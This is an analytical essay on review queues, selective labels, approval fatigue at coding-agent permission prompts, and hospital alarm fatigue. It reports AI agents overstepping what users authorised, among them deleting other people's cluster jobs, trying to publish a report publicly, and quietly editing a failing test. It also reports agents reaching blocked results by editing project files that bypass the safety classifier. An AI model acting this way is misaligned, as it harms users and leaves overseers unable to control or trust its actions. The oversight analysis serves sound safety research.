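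The proof assumes that everyone's performance is known. Wu and colleagues also give a method for learning it during the work, which raises the penalty for assigning cases to anyone who has been getting more than their share. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) tackles a related problem with fraud alerts. Its system predicts which analysts are likely to misjudge which alerts, then assigns a whole batch at once within each analyst's workload limit. In the central scenario, missing a fraud costs about 18 times as much as turning away an honest customer. Across all scenarios, the system reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, although the nine analysts were simulated.

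Teams usually know the average value of their reviews but rarely the value of the last one, and the average can mislead them. Suppose the top 40 loud flags contain ten of the 20 real problems, the other 960 contain the other ten, and the quiet flags are again all alike. A team reads 200 loud flags from the top and 300 quiet ones. Its loud reviews avert 0.58 units each on average and its quiet reviews avert 0.40, so a manager might move more people to the loud list. But after the first 40, another loud review averts only about 0.10 units. The best plan is to read those 40 and then 460 quiet flags, which averts 284 units. The current split averts 237, and moving everyone to the loud list would avert 148.

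Researchers who test for discrimination in police searches have studied the same mistake. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) describes a hypothetical force that searches anyone with at least a 10% chance of carrying a weapon, whatever their race. Its searches could find weapons 75% of the time for white people and 50% for black people if more of the white people it searched were almost certain to be carrying one. The lower success rate would suggest that officers searched black people on weaker evidence, even though they applied the same threshold to everyone. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) shows that the error can reverse the apparent direction of the bias, and finds that such cases occur in practice.

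As the review budget grows, the loss from a bad order rises, levels off and then shrinks. In the original queue, a team that can do 500 reviews averts 100 fewer units by reading loud flags first than by reading quiet flags first. The gap grows to 200 units at 1,000 reviews and stays there until 2,000, when a quiet-first team would have finished the quiet flags. It then shrinks to zero at 3,000 reviews, when the team reads every flag and averts all 1,000 units in either order.

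### Adding an automated filter

Hiring six times as many reviewers would be expensive, so the company might instead buy a filter that removes 90% of the false flags on both lists and keeps 90% of the real ones. This leaves 116 loud flags, of which 18 are real, and 520 quiet flags, of which 360 are real. The reviewers can now read 500 of the remaining 636.

| | Loud first | Quiet first |
|---|---|---|
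| No filter | 100 | 200 |
| Filter that removes 50% of false flags and keeps 90% of real ones | 177 | 310 |
| Filter that removes 90% of false flags and keeps 90% of real ones | 712 | 692 |

With the better filter, the order hardly matters, because people read most of the remaining queue either way. Loud flags also become slightly more valuable than quiet ones. Their precision rises almost eightfold, from 2% to 16%, while the precision of quiet flags, which started too high to rise eightfold, goes from 20% to 69%. The weaker filter leaves 1,668 flags, so the order still matters a lot. A team that wants to stop arguing about priorities therefore needs a filter strong enough to bring the queue close to its review budget.

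Suppose the filter is just as good at removing false flags and keeps 90% of the real loud cases, but only 30% of the real quiet ones. The queue shrinks to 116 loud flags and 280 quiet ones. People can read all 396 with time left over, yet they avert only 420 units of harm, because the filter has removed 280 real quiet cases that do 560 units of harm.

The reviewers couldn't learn this from the queue. They have no backlog, and about 35% of the flags they open are real, compared with 14% before the company installed the filter. They are also averting more than twice as much harm as they could have without it, so the purchase looks like a success, and in a sense it is. But the bias has moved from the reviewers into the filter, as could happen with Anthropic's priority scores, and reading the flags more carefully won't correct it.

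*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* found many losses of this kind among security alerts that AI systems dismissed before any analyst saw them. Across the five approaches it compared, investigations that found no records led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks. Anyone who spot-checked a few of those dismissals would have found about four in five correct, and might have concluded that finding no records was a good reason to close an alert. The paper also tested two kinds of automated review stage, and both reduced the number of correct decisions. In one count, 16 changes fixed a mistake and 79 created one.

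The team using the biased filter has time for 104 more reviews, which it could use to discover the filter's bias. If it reviewed a random sample of 104 quiet flags that the filter had discarded, it would find about 17 real problems, compared with about three in the same size sample from the good filter's discards. But a manager who sees an empty queue may cut the team instead.

### How an unread list comes to look harmless

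A filter can learn this bias from its reviewers. Suppose the company's reviewers read loud flags first for ten weeks. They confirm about 100 loud cases and no quiet ones, because they have not opened any quiet flags. Engineers then train a new monitor on the review records. If those records count unread flags as harmless, all 20,000 quiet flags will be labeled harmless. The new monitor will learn to flag similar transcripts less often, and the drop in quiet flags will look like an improvement, even though about 400 real quiet cases still occur each week.

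This is an example of the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A label is the known outcome of a case, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. In their main example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them, so the records cover only people whom judges considered safe enough to release.

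Selective labels also make it hard to test a better rule. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that made small loans and wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. The company could check whether borrowers repaid loans that an officer had approved but the system would have refused. It had no repayment data for applicants whom an officer had refused but the system would have approved. Similarly, the loud-first team can test a proposal to skip some loud flags, because it knows what those flags contained. But the team needs to start reading quiet flags, and it has no records to test that change.

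Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution, called contraction, uses differences between decision-makers. An analyst starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released and lets an algorithm remove the riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The analyst then compares how many of the remaining defendants failed to appear with how many of those released by the stricter judge did. A review team would need at least one person who reads many quiet flags, because there are no differences to use if everyone follows the same order. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that standard corrections need every case to have some chance of being selected. A model trained without examples of a group can only extrapolate from other groups, and may be wrong.

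Without any reviews, the number of real problems among 2,000 quiet flags could be from zero to 2,000. An outside figure can narrow that range. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) studied breast cancer in about 55,000 younger British women, of whom 51% had a mammogram within ten years. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 3% of the women who had the test. The rate for all such women is about 2% according to public statistics, which implies a rate of roughly 1% among the untested. A company could do something similar if it had an independent estimate of how often its agents' work goes wrong, perhaps from customer complaints, although these would miss quiet failures that customers don't notice.

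The bias can also grow over time. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model a police officer who visits one of two areas each day. A ball drawn from an urn determines which area, with red for one and black for the other. If the visit uncovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, which makes later visits to the same area more likely. If the chance of finding a crime is 10% in one area and 11% in the other, the officer eventually visits the second almost every day. If the rates are equal, the long-run split depends on the starting numbers of balls and luck.

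Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with crime records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. In a comparison of the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the estimates justified sending 56.7% of the police to the first, but the model ended up sending all of them there. Including reports from residents reduced the error but didn't remove it, even though the model assumed that residents report crime equally well everywhere. Real reporting is less even, and the researchers caution that their remedies might fail under those conditions.

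In the urn model, the area with more crime comes to dominate the draws, so a review team that starts with some quiet cases on record and chooses what to read based on its past discoveries would drift towards the quiet list. The loud-first team has no quiet cases on record, like an urn with no black balls, so it never draws one, however common the quiet problems are. A team that always reads quiet flags first has the same weakness in reverse. It averts more harm this week, but if agents gain wider access and the loud threats become real, its records will not show the change.

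The remedy in the policing model is to discount the incidents police discover in an area according to how often they visit it. If they spend 90% of their days in one area, the system should ignore 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. Survey researchers do much the same when they give more weight to people who were less likely to be sampled. Suppose the loud-first team picks 450 loud flags and 50 quiet flags at random and finds nine real problems among the loud flags and ten among the quiet ones, as it should expect. The two lists look about equally bad, but each loud flag had a 45% chance of review and each quiet flag had a 2.5% chance. Dividing nine by 0.45 gives 20, and dividing ten by 0.025 gives 400, which are the true totals. The team could not estimate the quiet total this way if quiet flags had no chance of review.

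### The price of random reviews

The 50 random quiet reviews raise the loud-first team's total for the week from 100 units of averted harm to 110, because each one averts 0.4 units instead of 0.2. A quiet-first team that moved 50 reviews to random loud flags would lose 10 of its 200 units, or 5%. Neither team knows in advance whether moving the reviews will help or hurt, but the possible loss is small.

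Reviewing a random sample of 50 quiet flags also gives a useful estimate of their precision. If the true precision is 20%, the estimate will be within about 11 percentage points of it 19 times out of 20. Quiet flags deserve priority over loud ones if their precision is above 10%, so in a typical week 50 reviews are just enough to tell whether they do. Two hundred reviews would halve the margin of error. A random sample of 50 loud flags would be much less informative, since there is a 36% chance that it would contain no real problems.

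Random sampling is not always necessary. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that fraud investigators have two goals that can compete, catching fraud and producing labels that improve the model. But it also cites an experiment on credit card data in which reviewing the likeliest frauds was the best way to do both. When fraud is very rare, a randomly chosen case is almost always an honest purchase, and the model already has many examples of those. This argument holds only for kinds of problem that the model already recognises. Reviewing the likeliest cases will not uncover a kind that the model scores as harmless, because those cases never reach the top of its ranking.

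The best amount of sampling changes over time. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) proves that, in a simple case, a decision-maker should be lenient at first, accepting some doubtful cases to see how they turn out, and become stricter as results accumulate. A review team would similarly sample heavily when it installs a monitor and less once it knows the precision of each list. But if a company replaces its agents every few months, its old samples become less relevant. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) makes both the age and the amount of audit evidence conditions for letting software act alone.

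Lykouris and Weng build sampling into the review queue. Their algorithm reserves a place for one post at a time that people review mainly to learn from, and fills it with a post of a type that the software is too unsure how to classify. Reviewers take that post first, but the limit of one means that learning can never use up their capacity. Lykouris and Weng argue that this works better than permanently assigning some staff to labelling, because the numbers of posts and reviewers keep changing.

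All of these methods are practical because problems are common among the quiet flags. Measuring how many problems a monitor catches is harder. Jarmak gives the example of a workload of 1,000 items with 20 defects. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one of them would change the estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points.

Rare problems that no monitor flags take the most work to find. A failure in one unflagged transcript in 10,000 is ten times rarer than the one in the earlier sampling example, so people would have to read ten times as many random transcripts, about 30,000, for the same 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At half an hour each, that is 15,000 hours, or more than seven people's work for a year.

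## Permission prompts in coding agents

Users of coding agents do similar work every day to the reviewers in the invented queue, but much less well than those reviewers, who recognised every real problem they opened, even on their 500th review of the week. Before an agent runs a command that could change something, the software around it can pause the agent and show a permission prompt, a box where the user can approve or refuse the proposed command. Each prompt is in effect a flag, and the reviewer is usually a programmer in the middle of other work who wants the agent to continue.

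Users can't sort permission prompts by risk. The prompts arrive one at a time, in the order the agent works, and they all look alike. A request to delete a database appears in the same box as a request to list the files in a folder. A dangerous command therefore gets attention only if the user is still reading the prompts when it comes up.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. The August figure, from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), is 97%. Anthropic infers that many users click "approve" by reflex.

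The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users review prompts carefully. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous commands will approve 99.9% of them. Careful and careless reviewers could therefore both produce a rate of 97%.

Users' settings are better evidence of how much the prompts bother them. Claude Code lets people write rules that approve a type of command in advance, and by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written one. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can also delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A narrow rule for harmless commands is sensible triage, but these broad rules also remove dangerous commands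 from review.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 incident reports, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions in advance, and in 31, the prompt told them too little. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. People write incident reports when something has gone wrong, so these numbers don't measure how often approving actions in advance does no harm.

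### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Testing whether people read permission prompts requires knowing which commands are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

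Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, a setting in which a classifier (a language model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) approves or blocks commands in the user's place. The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Both stopped 137 of them. The classifier blocked another 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that the classifier allowed.

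| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed the commands the classifier allowed, they would have caught six more, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. They refused about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to spot.

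The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like alarm fatigue, but it explains few of the misses. If the testers had kept up the early rate of 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved 874. The catch rate may have been low from the start because some testers already had a habit of clicking "approve" and others never thought of checking commands as part of the job.

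The comparison lacks a false-alarm rate for the classifier in these sessions. One that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

### Why users reject 39% of plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before starting work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual commands. They may reject plans more often because plans are rarer, because they are easier to read, or because more depends on them.

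Rarity does not seem to be the main reason users read plans more carefully than permission prompts, although plans are rarer and a programmer may answer dozens or hundreds of prompts in a day. If it were, the testers should have read the first few prompts of a session about as carefully as users read plans, but they caught only 17% of the dangerous commands at that stage. The comparison is loose, because testers who already used coding agents may have answered thousands of prompts before the study.

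The planted commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous, so unreadable text is a poor explanation for most of those approvals. Readability probably matters more in ordinary work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the reviewer very little information. Plans and previews of changed text give the most information. A user can judge a plan in plain English without working out what a command will do.

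The difference in stakes explains the figures best. A bad plan can waste an hour, and only the user knows whether it matches what they wanted, while most single commands put nothing at risk. It therefore makes sense for someone with limited attention to focus on plans. Low stakes would also explain why the testers did badly from the beginning, since a deleted file in a test environment did them no harm.

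Anthropic's figures can't show whether users review plans or permission prompts more carefully, because rejection rates also depend on how many plans and commands should be rejected. Users may also reject a plan just to change a detail. A better test would put the same dangerous step in a plan for some people and in a permission prompt for others, then compare how often each group catches it.

### Testers and owners

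If low stakes made the testers careless, people working on their own code may do better than 13.6%. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed 115, and found that scrutiny depends on trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. People who own the code have more to lose than testers, but they may also be more rushed and may trust an agent that has behaved well for months. Knowing that someone was evaluating them should, if anything, have made the testers more careful.

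Anthropic also had an interest in the result. Auto mode lets customers leave Anthropic's agents running for longer, and the company made it the default on several plans a week after publishing the experiment. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval prompts make people careless but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. Willison wanted independent confirmation of a separate claim, that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

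An experiment by Yan, described by Salerno and colleagues, gives some independent support for the finding about people. In it, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. When the agent overreached, a participant had usually approved the action explicitly. These participants, too, had nothing of their own at stake.

Anthropic has data from people using its coding agent for their own work. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and a model graded how much harm each action did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises them to review actions themselves when making high-stakes changes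 to live systems. Users who follow this advice will use manual approval where serious harm is most likely, so the gap could appear even if they review well.

Some users oversee their agents by interrupting them rather than by answering prompts. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports on an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. A catch rate at permission prompts doesn't measure this kind of oversight. But it depends on the user noticing a problem, and an agent that quietly edits a failing test gives the user little reason to interrupt.

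### An 81% miss rate for the classifier

Auto mode sorts actions into three groups. Claude Code carries out read-only actions, such as searching files, without a check. It also edits files inside the project without a check, because programmers can review those edits later. Everything else goes to a classifier, whose fast first stage errs towards blocking and whose slower second stage re-examines whatever the first stage blocked. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user returns to approving actions manually. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed, and the classifier blocked it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default on every plan.

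In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions and missed 17% of the overstepping cases, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

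In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode with 128 deliberately vague requests, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computer cluster where some of the jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Under the researchers' rules, 142 of these went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81%.

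Part of the difference comes from actions that never reached the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it sometimes edited the project file that recorded the jobs or stored objects, which had the same effect. These edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. Without them, the classifier missed 64 of 91 unauthorised actions, or 70%, and blocked 32% of the authorised ones it checked.

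Most of the remaining difference comes from the test cases. The planted commands in Anthropic's experiment were obviously dangerous. In the stress test, an authorised command and an unauthorised one could differ only in the name of a job, and the classifier had to work out which job the user meant. Ji and colleagues give this as the reason their rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) repeated the 128 tasks on newer versions of three coding agents. The agents' automatic checkers missed between 54% and 93% of the unauthorised actions. But 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had found while working, so the checkers couldn't reliably enforce them. When the checkers received a sentence stating the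 missing limits, for instance that the agent could delete only files owned by one named person, their miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they blocked fewer authorised actions. When the agents received the same sentence before starting, none of 384 runs produced an unauthorised action.

These sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete. Users' own rules may be much less effective. In Yan's experiment, policies that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or letting a model decide.

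Both stress tests also suggest that automatic checkers respond to how alarming an action looks. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode missed 94% of unauthorised actions when the request concerned a single named target and 78% when it covered a broad group. The mix of tasks explains some of that gap, but a command that deletes one colleague's work also looks more routine than one that deletes four people's.

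Yang and colleagues found a clearer example in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its checker rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. Once the limits were explicit, it gave 76 of 84 unauthorised actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk despite their low authorisation ratings, nearly always citing limited scope or reversibility.

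Neither study showed the same actions to people. A user who wrote a vague request knows whose jobs they meant, which the classifier doesn't, but this helps only if the user reads the prompt. It would make more sense to ask about ownership and limits once, before the work starts, than to rely on the user to notice a wrong name on the 60th command.

### A model of a reviewer who tires

Any tool that still sends some decisions to people has to determine how many. Turan modelled this choice in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 agent actions. Turan labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need a person's approval or an outright block, and 42 as safe. A program scores each action for risk, allows those below a threshold and escalates the others to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, or chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on the number of reviews so far, written as l:

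r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, l − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before they start to tire. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the minimum reliability, r_min, at 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 80% at the 35th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. For each capacity, Turan looked for the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

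| Capacity (reviews) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at the best rate | Let through if the program escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A program that escalates too few actions will allow dangerous ones by mistake, while one that escalates everything will exhaust the reviewer. If the program escalates 64% of 125 actions, the reviewer sees 80, and with a capacity of 25 their reliability averages about 65%. If it escalates all 125, the average falls to about 48%. The program scored the extra 45 actions as the least risky, and reviewing each one makes the reviewer a little less reliable on later ones.

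This result depends on the order of the reviews. If the reviewer could read the 80 riskiest actions first, reviewing the other 45 could do no harm in this model, because those reviews would come too late to affect the earlier ones. A team with a stored queue can sort its flags by risk, but a user who answers prompts while the agent works has to take them in the order they arrive.

Turan acknowledges assuming the fatigue rather than measuring it. The assumption matters because *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated several approval policies with a different model of fatigue, and their ranking changed with the fatigue settings. Fewer prompts helped only when the remaining prompts were the important ones.

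Anthropic's session data supply some of what Turan lacked. They support the idea that people catch less after many prompts, since the testers' catch rate fell by more than two-thirds, from 17% to 5%. But even at their freshest, the testers did worse than Turan's reviewer does when exhausted, who still catches 20%. If the testers' rate fell steadily from 17% to 5% over the first 50 prompts and then stayed there, they would catch about 9% of the dangerous commands in a run of 80 prompts and 7% in a run of 125. Cutting the number of prompts by a third would hardly matter, since more than nine in ten dangerous commands would get through either way.

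Two averages are also too few to draw a curve. Each tester saw one planted command, so the data don't show how one person's attention declines or how quickly it recovers after a break. If people with longer sessions were less careful to begin with, some of the drop may not be due to fatigue. The data also don't show how carefully someone would read a prompt that appeared only once a week, as prompts would with a good classifier.

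### Designing for the overseer

A person who sees one prompt a week may read it closely but no longer understand the work well enough to judge it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using and supervising AI agents wears down the skills that supervision requires. It draws on the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are to step in. The paper treats approval fatigue as a design failure and calls for developers to give overseers' needs the same importance as agents' capabilities.

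Some proposals slow the user down at important moments. A tool could ask users to record their own view before it shows the agent's recommendation, or to name the assumption their approval rests on. These steps would protect users' attention but also use some of it up. Thirty extra seconds on each of 200 prompts a day adds up to 100 minutes, so the method is practical only if there are few prompts.

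Mitchell and colleagues therefore also want users to make fewer, larger decisions. They recommend setting limits on what an agent may do without approval, letting software handle any check that needs no judgement, and having the user review all the changes together after the agent finishes a logical unit of work. These recommendations have much in common with auto mode and plan approval. Batch review suits changes that users can undo, but it comes too late to prevent actions they can't, such as deleting a database.

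Mitchell and colleagues also propose testing the overseers. An employer could plant known errors in an agent's work and give employees who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. Anthropic's experiment was a single such test. Regular tests would show how owners perform in their own jobs, and would make dangerous prompts more common, which should help because people tend to miss rare targets. If employees did as badly as the testers, though, nearly nine in ten would fail. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results.

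The other proposals concern how work is organised. They include shifts, enforced breaks, regular practice without AI, ending targets that reward volume, and ensuring that the person who approves an action is not the one who benefits from it. Breaks might prevent the catch rate from dropping from 17% to 5%, but they would do little to improve the poor starting rate. Incentives and separate roles look more promising for that. The evidence for most of these measures comes from other kinds of automation, and nobody has shown how much they would raise the catch rate at permission prompts.

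One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often partway through a multi-step plan. Many Claude Code users have adapted, in a sense, by approving broad classes of commands in advance or turning the prompts off.

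Careless approvals can also affect later agents, because developers often train models on people's feedback. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers count a tired user's approval as a success, agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may be worn out.

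A programmer working alone wants the job finished and also has to decide whether each step is safe. A company can separate these roles by requiring a second person to approve changes to live systems. That person would see far fewer requests than the programmer and would have less reason to hurry them through.

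## Hospital alarms

The testers in Anthropic's experiment may have approved so many dangerous commands because the stakes were low, but alarms are also missed in intensive care, where a patient may die if a nurse ignores a real one. Permission prompts aren't ranked by severity in advance. Hospitals have tried ranking their warnings this way, so that the worst ones sound different or stop the work altogether.

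### One alarm every eight minutes

Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms in March 2013. Most were silent text messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. Each occupied bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes.

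Four nurse researchers then examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. This figure doesn't apply to all 2.56 million alarms. One patient with a weak heart signal produced 45% of the alarms they examined, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the alarms from other patients were false too.

Many of the false alarms had simple causes. The monitors recorded the heart's electrical activity through seven leads, or angles of view, but the software did not use all of them. When a patient brushes their teeth, the movement can look like a deadly rhythm on six leads while the seventh shows a normal heartbeat. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one lead showed heartbeats. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the alarm threshold was 130. Nobody raised the threshold, and the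 monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days.

A correct alarm may also need no action. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, can kill, but guidelines don't call for treating short runs of it. The monitors correctly detected this rhythm 168 times, not counting one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of the 168 episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, and all 12 were life-threatening. The nurses had to find them among about 3,500 alarms of the same type.

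Missed alarms have contributed to patients' deaths. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several alarms for a low heart rate, which nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013), a warning from the body that accredits US hospitals, cites more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years in a Food and Drug Administration database. The Joint Commission's own database had 98 alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012, 80 of them fatal, according to ECRI, a non-profit organisation that assesses health technology.

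Hospitals under-report such events, so the true totals are probably higher. But an alarm-related death can involve an alarm that someone had turned off or set wrongly, so the counts don't show how many people died because staff had stopped listening to alarms. The Joint Commission responded with a National Patient Safety Goal for 2014 that required hospitals to make their alarm systems safer (*Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*).

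### Why people respond less

Psychologists use the term "cry-wolf effect" for the loss of response after false alarms. Shlomo Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984) describes experiments in which volunteers waited for an electric shock that the experimenter then called off. When the experimenter threatened them again, they showed weaker physical signs of fear.

James Bliss and colleagues (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave people a task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants answered alarms at roughly the rate at which they were true. A nurse who did the same with the heart-rhythm alarms at UCSF would answer about 11% of them and, if choosing at random, would miss 89% of the real ones. Real nurses should do better, because they can glance at the heart trace and they know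 the patient.

The engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer separates two kinds of trust in a warning system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means taking no precautions when it is silent. False alarms mainly damage compliance, while missed emergencies mainly damage reliance. A hospital that removes false alarms should therefore see faster responses to those that remain. But its nurses may check a patient less often if they trust a quiet monitor, so the hospital needs to be more certain that the monitor will not miss an emergency.

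Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) looked for the cry-wolf effect by filming nurses at work in a children's hospital. Nurses responded more slowly to an alarm when they had heard more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. The study was observational, and a hectic shift could both set off more alarms and slow the nurses down. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a 2025 review, reports that more than half of nurses disable or silence alarms.

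*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined whether people tire of warnings because they get too many at once or because the same ones have been appearing for months. The study covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who together had received 1.27 million computer reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell as more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

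These results favour overload as the explanation and imply a limit on how many reminders are useful. The typical clinician received about three reminders per visit and accepted about 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. If each extra reminder cut the acceptance rate by 30%, a clinician who received six per visit would accept only about 0.4, about as many as a clinician who received one. However, the study compared different clinicians, so other differences between them may explain some of the drop.

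### Severity tiers for drug alerts

Hospital software also alerts doctors when they order a drug that interacts badly with one the patient already takes. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert. Ancker and colleagues cite override rates of 49% to 96%. Severity tiers are supposed to reduce overrides by making alerts for dangerous combinations look and behave differently from alerts for doubtful ones.

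*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same checking service. One displayed alerts differently according to severity, and the other did not. The study covered 71,350 alerts from February 2004 to February 2005.

| Alerts accepted | Hospital with tiers | Hospital without tiers |
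|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All alerts | 29% | 10% |

Doctors at the hospital with tiers accepted 100% of the most severe alerts because these were hard stops, which do not let the order go through. A presentation slide, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, labels the two figures "100% (hard stop) vs 34% (not a hard stop)". The 100% is therefore evidence that hard stops work, not that doctors paid more attention. Doctors without hard stops overrode two-thirds of the most severe alerts, which is why a hospital might want them.

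The moderate tier is better evidence about attention because doctors at the hospital with tiers were free to override those alerts and did so 71% of the time. They still accepted almost three times the share that doctors at the other hospital did. The slide suggests that they were less tired of alerts because fewer interrupted them. That is plausible, but the hospitals may have differed in other ways, and doctors were not randomly assigned to the two systems.

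Paterno and colleagues measured how doctors responded to the alerts, not what happened to patients, so the study can't show that tiers prevented any injuries. A doctor can accept an unimportant alert and deprive a patient of a useful drug, or override a serious one and safely manage the risk with blood tests.

A hard stop can cause harm when the alert is wrong for the patient. Penn Medicine describes a trial of a "nearly hard stop" on prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can make it dangerously strong. Doctors who got the nearly hard stop did what its designers wanted 57.2% of the time, compared with 13.5% for doctors under standard practice. After six months the university's review board ended the trial because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed. None of them came to harm, but four delays is a substantial number for a trial that produced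 only 342 alerts across both groups. Doctors can dismiss an ordinary false alarm with a click, but a mistaken hard stop withholds treatment, so the top tier of alerts has to be right nearly every time.

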